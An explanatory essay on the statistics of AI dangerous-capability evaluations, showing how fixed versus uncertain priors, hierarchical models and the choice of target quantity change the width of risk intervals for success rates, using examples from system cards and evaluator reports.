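# Fixed and Uncertain Priors in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations: How Hyperparameters Affect the Width of Risk Intervals

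## How a dangerous-capability test produces an interval

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would bring someone closer to causing serious harm, such as writing a working exploit for a web browser or planning how to acquire a pathogen. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and outside evaluators run their own. The result is often a success rate, the share of attempts in which the system completed the task. Because there are few attempts and even fewer tasks, the observed rate is a rough estimate of the true one. An interval shows this uncertainty as a range of plausible values. Its width depends on both the data and the analyst's assumptions about how success rates differ across kinds of tasks.

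An ordinary benchmark measures whether a system can complete certain tasks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets a harder standard for dangerous-capability evaluations, which should measure how much a model adds to what a particular actor could already do to cause a specified harm. (Alignment tests measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, but a model that does so can still help someone cause harm.) A success rate meets only part of this standard because it leaves out the attacker's money, materials and access. A *risk interval*, meaning an interval for the rate at which a system succeeds at dangerous tasks, therefore doesn't give a range for the probability of harm.

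### Why the tasks are few

Running the tests is expensive. According to *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) for analysing evaluation results, solving a single task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, the chunks of text by which providers bill. Writing the tasks also requires scarce experts. Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the long-form virology evaluation consists of two tasks, which Anthropic needed three outside organisations to develop.

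Secrecy also keeps the pool of test items small, because volunteers cannot add to a secret test as they can to an open benchmark. Anthropic's RNA design task uses unpublished sequences so that the answers cannot have appeared in any model's training data, and CSIS wants developers to disclose their methods without publishing instructions that would enable misuse.

Tasks also become less useful as models improve. In June, METR (2026), a research group that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model can do. METR said it would have to develop more hard tasks to do so. The shortage is worst for the most realistic tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's suite has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. AISI has only two cyber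 ranges, which are simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

### Two successes in ten attempts

One of those ranges, for example, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

Suppose that the attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same unknown probability θ. A Bayesian analysis begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over θ that expresses what the analyst considers plausible before seeing any results. The plainest choice is the uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Two successes and eight failures have a probability proportional to θ²(1−θ)⁸. Multiplying the prior by this quantity, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, yields the *posterior*, the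 distribution over θ after the data:

$$p(\theta \mid 2 \text{ of } 10)\ \propto\ 1 \times \theta^{2}(1-\theta)^{8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(3, 9)$$

A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Updating a beta prior adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. Here, 2 successes and 8 failures give Beta(1+2, 1+8), which has a mean of 0.25. This is higher than the observed success rate of 0.20 because the uniform prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure.

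The middle 95% of Beta(3, 9) runs from 0.06 to 0.52. This is a 95% *credible interval*, meaning that, given the statistical model and the prior, θ has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the same range, which gives an interval from 0.11 to 0.61. Both intervals are very wide, so ten attempts per model are too few to tell which is the better attacker. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 too, and chance alone could easily produce the change from 2 to 3.

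A *confidence interval* has a different guarantee. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, whatever that value is. The standard exact method gives 0.03 to 0.56 for 2 successes in 10. The frequency with which a method's intervals contain the truth is its *coverage*, which can also be calculated for Bayesian intervals. If the true rate is 0.2, the uniform-prior interval contains it when the system succeeds zero to four times, which happens in 96.7% of experiments. If the true rate is 0.3, the interval contains it for one to five successes, and coverage drops to 92.4%. Averaged over true rates that follow the uniform prior, coverage is exactly 95%. In general, a credible interval has the right average coverage when true rates follow its own prior. If they follow another distribution, average coverage can be above or below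 95%.

### Attempts inside tasks, tasks inside families

The calculation above covers one task. Most evaluations combine several, which makes even the number of observations a matter of judgement. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) includes an example from Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, of a science test with 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 samples per question. The sample size could be taken as 3, 150 or 1,500, because answers to the same question resemble each other, and questions on the same topic may too.

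*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyzes a data set of 20 tasks with 20 runs each and a mean score of 0.4825. If the analyst treats all 400 runs as independent, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 0.025. Accounting for the grouping of runs by task raises it to 0.073, nearly three times as much. A rough 95% interval then runs from 0.34 to 0.63, compared with 0.43 to 0.53 for the pooled calculation. Most of the error comes from having only 20 tasks, so more runs per task would barely help. Noise within tasks contributes only 0.020, and since the components add as squares, removing it would lower the standard error from 0.073 to about 0.071.

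The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents that includes safety tasks, the pilot value for repeated trials of a task was 0.48. For estimating an average over tasks, the standard formula counts n attempts on one task as n/(1 + 0.48(n−1)) independent attempts. Five attempts therefore count as about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand as about 2.1.

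Tasks also cluster into *task families*, which are groups of similar tasks, such as variants of one kind of exploit, whose results tend to rise and fall together. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program by operating a computer screen, has nine families of web tasks and a set of game tasks derived from twelve source games, with three attempts at each task. It computes its intervals by bootstrap, which means it draws tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the result, repeats this 20,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated results. It then does the same with whole families, so that related tasks enter or leave the sample together.

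Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, described resampling of this sort as an implicit model of how the data arose. The explicit alternative is to write the model down. For nested evaluation data it has the form

$$(\mu, \tau)\ \longrightarrow\ \theta_{\text{family}}\ \longrightarrow\ p_{\text{task}}\ \longrightarrow\ \text{success or failure on each attempt}$$

Each family of tasks has a success rate θ. These rates vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, called the *between-family spread*. Within a family, the tasks' success rates p vary around θ, and each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. Both μ and τ are *hyperparameters* because they describe the distribution of the families' success rates and cannot be observed directly in any single attempt.

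With such a model, each family's estimate draws on the others. If τ is zero, all families share one rate and the analyst may merge their results. If τ is very large, each family's estimate depends almost entirely on its own results. In between, the model pulls each estimate part of the way toward the overall mean, and pulls it further when τ is small or the family has few attempts. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

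The interval can depend heavily on the spread of the prior, as an example with a beta prior shows. Suppose the system succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts on one family, those attempts share one success rate, and the mean rate across families is 0.2. If the rates across families follow Beta(2, 8), with a spread of about 0.12, the posterior for this family is Beta(7, 13) and the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.57. If they follow Beta(20, 80), with a spread of about 0.04, the posterior is Beta(25, 85) and the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.31. The second interval is less than half as wide and excludes the observed success rate of 0.5, even though the ten attempts are the same.

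### What developers and evaluators publish

*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* criticized companies in March 2025 for typically giving single numbers with no interval. By late 2026 reporting had become inconsistent, sometimes within one document. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 contains all the variants.

In biology, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. The text gives no interval for either score, although the first is only 0.01 above that level. Two other biology tests in the same card have 95% bootstrap intervals. For the RNA task, Anthropic made eight attempts and plotted each run, but runs on a single task can't show how performance would vary across others.

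Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the biology results from the successor model's card, which are reported as counts. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. He objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed its decision.

The cyber tests have far more data. For an evaluation on the browser Firefox 147, Anthropic ran five trials from each of 50 categories of crash, and Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of the 250. The text gives no interval here either. If we treat the trials as independent and use a uniform prior, the interval for the success rate is 0.954 to 0.991. But the total of 245 doesn't show how the failures were spread across categories. The standard error calculated from category averages is about 0.009 if the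 five failures came from five different categories, and 0.020 if they all came from one. Trials from different categories may not be independent either, because the model surveys the available crashes and picks one to develop, so they could end on the same bug.

Numbers are hardest to get for autonomy, the capacity to do long stretches of work such as AI research without human help. Anthropic's card gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 on a capability index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The interval comes from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This is meant to show how the choice of benchmarks affects the score, but it probably understates the effect. For a plain average, the scatter across random 80% subsamples is half the ordinary standard error, and the card contains no mention of a correction for this.

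METR (2026) stated its November conclusions about Mythos 5.2 in words. It called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It based this primarily on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, together with information from Anthropic. Words may well be the sensible way to report such evidence, because a bootstrap over one task would draw the same task every time.

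### The assumption about spread

With so few families, resampling gives little information about how much they vary, so the interval depends more on a model's assumptions. The model needs a value for the between-family spread, or a distribution over possible values. One option is to choose the constants in advance. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) does this in a related setting. It represents an AI agent by several capabilities and gives each the same normal prior on a logarithmic scale, with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.8. These constants were chosen to make the prior broad, and later estimates use the full posterior for each capability. The agent's results update the capability estimates, but the prior's standard deviation stays fixed at 0.8.

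In a dangerous-capability evaluation the corresponding number is τ, and the data provide little information about it. An analyst with nine families has only nine success rates, each measured with error, from which to estimate how much such rates vary, and an analyst with two virology tasks has only two. Entering a single value for τ, whether judged or estimated, and then treating the distribution of rates across families as known leaves uncertainty about τ out of the calculation. Whether this makes the reported interval too narrow, and by how much, depends first on which success rate the analyst wants it to contain.

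## Which success rate the interval describes

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on five families of cyber tasks, with ten attempts at each, and the system succeeds 0, 1, 3, 7 and 9 times. Its overall success rate is 20 out of 50, or 0.40. If we treat the 50 attempts as independent, the standard error is 0.07 and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.54. That interval is too wide for one reasonable question about this system and much too narrow for others.

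### Four target quantities

Write θ₁ to θ₅ for the true success rates in the five families and assume, for simplicity, that all attempts within a family share one rate. The analyst might want an interval for any of these:

- the suite average, which is the mean true rate over the tasks actually tested, here (θ₁ + … + θ₅)/5;
- the family rate, which is the true rate in one tested family, such as θ₅ for the family with nine successes;
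- the population mean μ, which is the average rate over a larger population of families from which the five came;
- the new-family rate θ_new, which is the true rate in a family nobody has tested.

According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, evaluators often publish one accuracy figure without making clear whether it is the suite average or the population mean. NIST calls the suite average "benchmark accuracy", meaning performance on the questions in the benchmark, and the population mean "generalized accuracy", meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

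The suite average is a reasonable target. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) defends it for benchmarks and audits, where evaluators often build the test set in advance and treat it as the population of interest. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate it by putting a separate beta prior on each prompt's success rate, updating it with repeated runs, and combining the posteriors. The posteriors also give intervals for other summaries of the tested prompts, such as the lowest success rate among them. When evaluators are testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, the prompt it refuses least reliably may matter more than the average.

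Medical statisticians have distinguished the other targets for longer, because they have the same problem when they combine studies. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, distinguish the effect in each study, the mean effect, and the effect in a new study. In their example, 14 studies compare how well people with eating disorders and healthy controls switch between tasks. The 95% interval for the mean difference is 0.18 to 0.55, and for the difference in a new study it is −0.12 to 0.84. The average deficit is therefore clearly above zero, but the true effect in a new study could plausibly be below zero. Higgins and colleagues also constructed 80 artificial studies with very different effects whose mean and standard error exactly match those of eight real, consistent trials, so a reader shown only the interval for the mean could not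 tell the two collections apart.

The distinction between enumerative and analytic studies in Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) helps in choosing among the targets. An enumerative study estimates something about a fixed list of items, such as a fair price for an inventory. Analytic studies, such as tests of an insecticide, guide action on a process that will keep producing new cases. Most uses of a dangerous-capability evaluation are analytic, since a developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the tasks that attackers will bring to it.

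### Variance between tasks and within them

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, by Mirco Milletarì and Tuhin Kundu of Microsoft, derives how far an observed average can stray from the population mean. Suppose there are M tasks with n attempts each. The tasks are drawn independently from a population in which true success rates p have mean μ and variance σ_b², the between-task variance.

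Hold the M tasks fixed for a moment. The observed rate on task i then has variance p_i(1−p_i)/n from the luck of the attempts. Averaging over M independent tasks divides the typical size of this variance by M, which gives σ_w²/(nM), where σ_w² is the population average of p(1−p). Now suppose instead that the analyst knows every p_i exactly. The suite average would still miss μ, because another draw of M tasks would have had other rates, and the variance from this source is σ_b²/M. The law of total variance adds the two parts:

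$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\bar p\mid p_1,\dots,p_M)\big]}_{\text{luck of the attempts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\bar p\mid p_1,\dots,p_M]\big)}_{\text{choice of tasks}}=\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/n}{M}$$

Increasing the number of attempts n shrinks only the within-task term of the variance. That term is the suite average's entire variance, so enough attempts can make its interval arbitrarily narrow. The variance for the population mean also includes the between-task term σ_b²/M, which more attempts don't reduce.

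The algebra is the same for families as for tasks, with σ_b now the between-family spread τ. In the five-family example, a success-or-failure outcome with mean 0.40 has a total variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The intraclass correlation estimated from the counts is about 0.51, so roughly half of that variance lies between families. Rounding to half puts 0.12 between families and 0.12 within them. The standard error for the population mean is then √((0.12 + 0.012)/5) = 0.162, and a million attempts per family would lower it only to 0.155. Spreading the original 50 attempts over ten families, five each, would lower it to 0.120.

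Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion for a budget of 400 runs. If the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. That ratio implies an intraclass correlation of 0.83, which is higher than any they measured, but the reduction is still 65% at a correlation of 0.5. However, their recommended standard error for overall accuracy divides all the variance by the total number of runs, which contradicts the variance formula later in their paper.

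Adding tasks can run into a similar limit. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks to measure how reliably they rank models. A model acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions, and nine of the benchmarks had been run with only two or three scaffolds. Where limited scaffold coverage is the main source of uncertainty, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking (on a scale from 0 to 1) by at most 0.097. Rankings of complete systems, each a model paired with a scaffold, already had a reliability of 0.935 or above. An interval for a success rate should therefore be reported with the model and scaffold it applies to. All four targets here are for one model in one scaffold, and an attacker may use another.

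### What fifty attempts are worth

The variance formula can also be written as a correction to the naive one. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{Mn}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

The fraction is the variance of an average of Mn independent attempts. The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases that variance. For five families of ten attempts with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 50 attempts carry as much information as 50/5.5, or about nine, independent ones. Adding more attempts per family cannot raise this number above M/ρ, which is ten here.

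That count applies to the population mean. For the suite average, the same 50 attempts give a more precise estimate than 50 independent ones would, because fixing the number of attempts per family removes one source of variation. The variance is 0.12/50 instead of 0.24/50, the same as for 100 independent attempts. The interval at the start of the section has a standard error of 0.07, which is too large for the suite average (0.05) and too small for the population mean (0.16). NIST found the same excess width when it applied the simple standard error to benchmark accuracy.

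A correlation of 0.5 is in line with measurements from repeated runs of one task. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times per question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of retrieval. Repeated judgements by a language model can be even more correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, and for the most correlated model, ten more ratings raised that number from 1.116 to 1.123.

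However, these are correlations within a single task or item. Two attempts at different tasks in a family share the family's general difficulty but not the features of a particular task, so in the nested model their correlation is at most that of two attempts at the same task, and usually lower. Measured task correlations are therefore a poor guide to the between-family spread.

### How much the spread matters for each target

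The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the five-family example under two assumptions about the spread of success rates across families. The rates follow a beta distribution with mean 0.40, which is Beta(3.6, 5.4) when the intraclass correlation is 0.1 and Beta(0.4, 0.6) when it is 0.5. The row for the population mean uses the variance formula and treats only the spread as known. The other rows also treat the mean as known.

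| Target quantity | Spread 0.15 (correlation 0.1) | Spread 0.35 (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Suite average | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| Rate in the family with 9 successes in 10 | 0.44 to 0.85 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| Population mean | 0.21 to 0.59 | 0.08 to 0.72 |
| Rate in an untested family | 0.13 to 0.72 | 0.00 to 0.99 |

The suite average hardly changes because the shifts from partial pooling cancel out. They cancel only because the prior's mean matches the data. If the analyst had fixed the mean at 0.10 and kept the correlation of 0.1, the centre of the interval would drop from 0.40 to 0.26. With more attempts per family, this drop would shrink towards zero.

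For the single family, the spread affects the interval's position more than its width. Under the smaller spread, the interval's upper end is 0.85, below the observed rate of 0.9, because the model implies that much of that family's success was luck.

The interval for the population mean depends directly on the spread between families through σ_b²/M, but this term shrinks as the number of families, M, grows. A new family has no attempts of its own, so its interval is essentially the assumed distribution of rates across families, plus any uncertainty about the mean. In the usual approximation from Higgins and colleagues, the variance for a new study is τ² plus the squared standard error of the mean, and only the second term goes to zero as studies accumulate. That approximation relies on normality, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out. Applied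 to the raw rates in our example, it would give an interval from −0.82 to 1.62, so the table uses beta distributions instead.

The difference is greater for an attacker who can try several task families and keep whichever works. Under the larger spread, a new family has a 13% chance of a true success rate above 0.9, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of ten new families exceeds 0.9. Under the smaller spread, with the same mean, the chance for ten families is about 0.1%.

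### Whether the families are a random sample

The discussion of the population mean and the new family has assumed that the tested families are random draws from some population. Dangerous-capability tasks are not drawn at random, because experts write them to match particular threats and evaluators keep the ones that are hard for current models, as METR did in its test of Mythos 5. Milletarì and Kundu present independent sampling as a modelling assumption and warn that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model. In their example, an agent succeeds at one kind of task with probability 0.2 and at another with probability 0.8. The same agent has a population mean of 0.35 if the first kind makes up three quarters of the population, and 0.65 if it makes up one quarter.

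Berk and Freedman (2001) make the harshest criticism of this kind of assumption in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, which is about criminology. They argue that researchers in that field take whatever data are convenient and treat them as a random sample from a population that is defined only as whatever the sample could have come from. Inferences to imaginary populations, they write, "are also imaginary". They make the same criticism of meta-analysis, whose random-effects models have the same form as the models for task families.

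They also show that dependence between cases can make the textbook standard error too small even when the dependence is hard to notice. In one simulation, a probation officer cites the next case with probability 0.5 after a citation and 0.1 otherwise. For 17 citations in 100 cases, the textbook standard error is 0.038 and the correct one is 0.058. If the officer's decision instead depends on one of the last four cases, chosen at random, the correct standard error is 0.062, but the correlation between neighbouring cases is only about 0.12, too weak for most researchers to notice. People who write evaluation tasks could easily create this sort of dependence by adapting a task that worked last time.

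*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) applies a similar objection to AI. A system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real-world tasks don't come from standard sets.

Higgins and colleagues reply that the model requires no sampling. They agree that studies are not drawn at random, since researchers design each study in light of earlier ones. They rely instead on *exchangeability*, the judgement that the true effects may differ but nothing known beforehand indicates which will be larger. Formally, the joint distribution of θ₁, …, θ_k stays the same under any relabelling. Under broad conditions, rates that an analyst regards as exchangeable behave like independent draws from a common unknown distribution, which is all the hierarchical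 model requires.

This answers the objection about sampling, but the judgement that tasks are exchangeable can still be wrong, and for dangerous tasks it is often wrong in a known direction. AISI sorts its narrow cyber tasks into four difficulty tiers, so its analysts know beforehand which rates should be higher. They could reasonably treat tasks as exchangeable within a tier but not across tiers, which Higgins and colleagues call partial exchangeability. If evaluators kept a set of families because earlier models failed at them, an untested family is likely to be easier than the interval suggests. A family that an attacker picks because the model is good at it is not exchangeable with the tested ones, however the families are described.

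Berk and Freedman would rather that researchers draw real random samples, and sometimes evaluators can. Mustahsan and colleagues picked their 50 FRAMES questions at random from 824, so they can generalize their results to the other 774, though not to questions that nobody has written. When random sampling isn't possible, an analyst can treat the data as the whole population and give up generalizing. That is coherent, and it is sufficient for the suite average or a single tested family, but the developer then can't conclude anything about other tasks, which are the reason for running the evaluation. The statistician William Meeker says in a talk summarized in the Deming Institute's *Reliability* that there is no statistical method for extrapolating.

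Any claim beyond the tested tasks needs an assumption that connects them to the untested ones. An informal argument that an AI model "cannot write working exploits" because it failed on five task families relies on such an assumption as heavily as a hierarchical model does, but in the hierarchical model the assumption is explicit. Exchangeability is a defensible choice when the analyst can describe what kind of new family it is supposed to cover. It justifies giving the families a common distribution, but it doesn't determine how wide that distribution is, and the interval for a new family depends almost entirely on that width.

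## What it means to fix a prior

"Fixing the prior" can refer to several ways of setting how much success rates vary across families, and these can give very different intervals from the same results.

### One model, five treatments

Suppose family j has n_j attempts and y_j successes, and all its attempts share one success rate θ_j. The rates vary across families according to a beta distribution:

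$$y_j \mid \theta_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j,\theta_j), \qquad \theta_j \mid \mu,\kappa \sim \text{Beta}\big(\kappa\mu,\ \kappa(1-\mu)\big)$$

The hyperparameters are the mean μ and the *concentration* κ, which measures how tightly the rates cluster around μ. The intraclass correlation is 1/(κ+1) and the between-family spread τ is √(μ(1−μ)/(κ+1)), so a large κ means a small spread. If both hyperparameters are known, the posterior mean for a family is a weighted average of μ and the family's observed rate:

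$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+n_j}\,\mu+\frac{n_j}{\kappa+n_j}\cdot\frac{y_j}{n_j}$$

The prior therefore counts as much as κ extra attempts with success rate μ. The table applies five treatments of μ and κ to the earlier example, in which a system succeeded 0, 1, 3, 7 and 9 times in ten attempts at each of five families. The last column gives the 95% interval for the family with nine successes.

| Treatment | Mean μ | Concentration κ | Interval |
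|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flat priors | 0.5 | 2 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Constant spread | 0.40 | 9, chosen in advance | 0.44 to 0.85 |
| Plug-in estimate | 0.40, estimated | about 1, estimated | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| Complete pooling | uniform prior | infinite | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| Full hierarchical model | has a prior | has a prior | about 0.60 to 0.99 with one published hyperprior, 0.28 to 0.54 with another |

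An independent flat prior, Beta(1, 1), is the special case with μ = 0.5 and κ = 2. It implies a spread of 0.29 and an intraclass correlation of one third, even though it appears to assume nothing about families. It also prevents one family's results from affecting another's estimate, because they could do so only by changing what the analyst believes about μ or κ, and both are fixed.

When the spread is fixed, the analyst chooses κ (or τ) and usually estimates the mean, μ. Complete pooling is the extreme case, where the spread is zero. A plug-in method estimates both μ and κ from the results, then treats the estimates as if they were the true values.

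The full model gives μ and κ a prior of their own, the *hyperprior*, and averages over every plausible pair of values:

$$p(\theta_j \mid y)=\int p(\theta_j \mid y,\mu,\kappa)\;p(\mu,\kappa \mid y)\;d\mu\,d\kappa$$

A fixed prior or a plug-in method replaces the second factor with a point mass at a single pair of values. The full model also fixes constants, but one level up, in the hyperprior.

### A flat prior for every prompt

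A flat prior is the simplest to apply. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) puts a uniform prior on each question's outcome probabilities, which is Beta(1, 1) when answers are either right or wrong. Kher and colleagues also use Beta(1, 1) for a chatbot comparison, but they use Beta(0.5, 0.5) for JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts more weight near 0 and 1, and they chose it because they expected a model to refuse a given request nearly always or nearly never.

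The choice between such priors can change the results a great deal. Kher and colleagues estimated how many of 100 harmful requests GPT-4o mini refuses more than 95% of the time, and repeated the analysis with five symmetric priors from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1). With five responses per request, the average error in that count differed by 60 requests between the best prior and the worst. The difference is this large because the prior strongly affects the estimate for each request. For example, if the model refused a request all five times, the probability that the request's refusal rate is above 0.95 is 26% under Beta(1, 1) and 89% under Beta(0.1, 0.1).

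A flat prior causes a different problem for averages over many prompts. It pulls every prompt's estimate toward 0.5. If most of the true rates are low, nearly all of these errors are upward, so they don't cancel out, but the interval for the average still narrows as prompts are added. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They ran a small language model, Mamba-2.8B, 25 times on each prompt in a test of whether it invents JavaScript packages. The observed rate was 0.04. Independent flat priors gave 0.07, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.09, which excludes the observed rate. This estimate is close to the formula's result for one success in 25, which is 2/27, or about 0.074. On a dangerous-capability test with low success rates, the same prior would overstate the suite average and give it a narrow interval.

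Llewellyn and colleagues call their method a Bayesian hierarchical model, but its hierarchy has no parameter for how much groups of prompts differ. The method groups prompts with similar wording and treats the number of groups as unknown. All prompts in a group share one rate, which is complete pooling, and each group's rate has an independent Beta(1, 1) prior. In a test using terminal control codes, complete pooling of all the prompts gave Mamba a rate of 0.31 with an interval so narrow that both ends round to 0.31, while the ordinary confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.40.

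A fixed prior can also include information from earlier models. Hariri and colleagues let the analyst add an older version's results to the prior as if they were extra attempts. Suppose the old version failed a task ten times out of ten and the new one succeeds in three of five attempts. With a flat prior, the interval for the new version is 0.22 to 0.88. With the old results added, it is 0.07 to 0.46, which is narrower but excludes the observed rate of 0.6. This makes the prior a poor choice when the test is meant to find out whether the new model can do something the old one couldn't. Hariri and colleagues suggest such priors for closely related models and leave a full study of them to future work.

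### Constants and estimates used as known values

*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) combines robot-manipulation benchmarks into one rating scale in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success). It estimates the average capability but fixes the standard deviation around that average at 2. A second constant sets how much a robot policy's results on one benchmark inform its rating on others. The paper calls this the most important choice, and the value was chosen by hiding benchmarks and checking how well the model predicted them. A fixed penalty in a regression has the same effect as a fixed standard deviation, and METR uses one to estimate how long a task a model can complete.

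*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how AI agents improve software artifacts, uses a plug-in method. It estimates μ and κ for each task from the mean and variance of the pooled results, and caps κ at 100. Without the cap, the estimate of κ becomes infinite whenever the results vary no more than expected by chance, and the method becomes complete pooling by default.

A method can estimate the hyperparameters and still account for the error in those estimates. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a mixture of beta distributions to the success rates by maximum likelihood. They then compute intervals by the delta method, which approximates how sampling error in the fitted parameters carries over to the final metric. Their method therefore falls between a plug-in and a full model.

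Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, combine a plug-in mean with a constant concentration. They built their method for a competition in which a program predicts how an AI system will do on a new benchmark after seeing at most 31 of its results. The prior mean comes from 17.7 million public responses, and the concentration is always 2:

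$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(2m,\ 2(1-m)\big), \qquad \text{prediction after } s \text{ successes in } n = \frac{2m+s}{2+n}$$

Because the concentration is so low, the effect of a wrong mean shrinks quickly as results accumulate. Changing m from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the prediction by 0.8 × 2/(n+2), which is 0.05 after 31 results but 0.32 after three, a more typical number of attempts for an expensive task.

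Ergun and colleagues acknowledge that their posterior does not fully represent uncertainty in the estimated mean. This uncertainty is small for the average over all public benchmarks but can be large for a single model, because a model gets its own mean once it has results from just two benchmark families. If rates vary across families as much as a concentration of 2 implies, the standard error of an average over two families is about 0.2.

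Ergun and colleagues chose the concentration from five candidates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). The score, averaged over the different numbers of revealed results, was 0.200 for a concentration of 2, 0.209 for 8 and 0.229 for 32. This is reasonable evidence for the predictions, but it can't validate the intervals, because the Brier score here depends only on the posterior mean, whereas the concentration also sets the width of the posterior. They did not evaluate coverage. The millions of public responses did not help much on their development data either. A constant mean of 0.5, which makes the prior exactly uniform, scored slightly better than the estimated means (0.1996 against 0.2003).

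### The constants inside a full model

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses a fixed Beta(1, 1) prior when questions are independent and a full hierarchical model when they come in clusters. The full model is the one at the start of this section, with a uniform prior on μ and a Gamma(1, 1) prior, with mean 1, on κ. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses the same model but puts an exponential prior with mean 10,000 on each of the two beta parameters, κμ and κ(1−μ). The resulting prior on μ is still uniform, but κ has a prior mean of 20,000.

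Longjohn and colleagues chose these constants to allow a wide range of values, but their hyperprior strongly favours nearly identical rates across families, since the prior probability that κ is below 100 is only 0.005%. With the data from our five families, the posterior probability that κ is below 100 is still only about 0.1%, even though the observed rates run from 0 to 0.9. The interval for the family with nine successes is then 0.28 to 0.54, the same as under complete pooling, compared with about 0.60 to 0.99 under the hyperprior of Bowyer and colleagues. Both models are fully hierarchical and average over uncertainty in κ.

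The choice was harmless for Longjohn and colleagues' own data, an image benchmark with 19 tasks, because each task had enough test images (between 711 and 73,728) that the hyperprior had little effect. Their hierarchical and bootstrap intervals for the top model's average accuracy are nearly the same, at 67.7 to 68.2 and 67.8 to 68.1 respectively.

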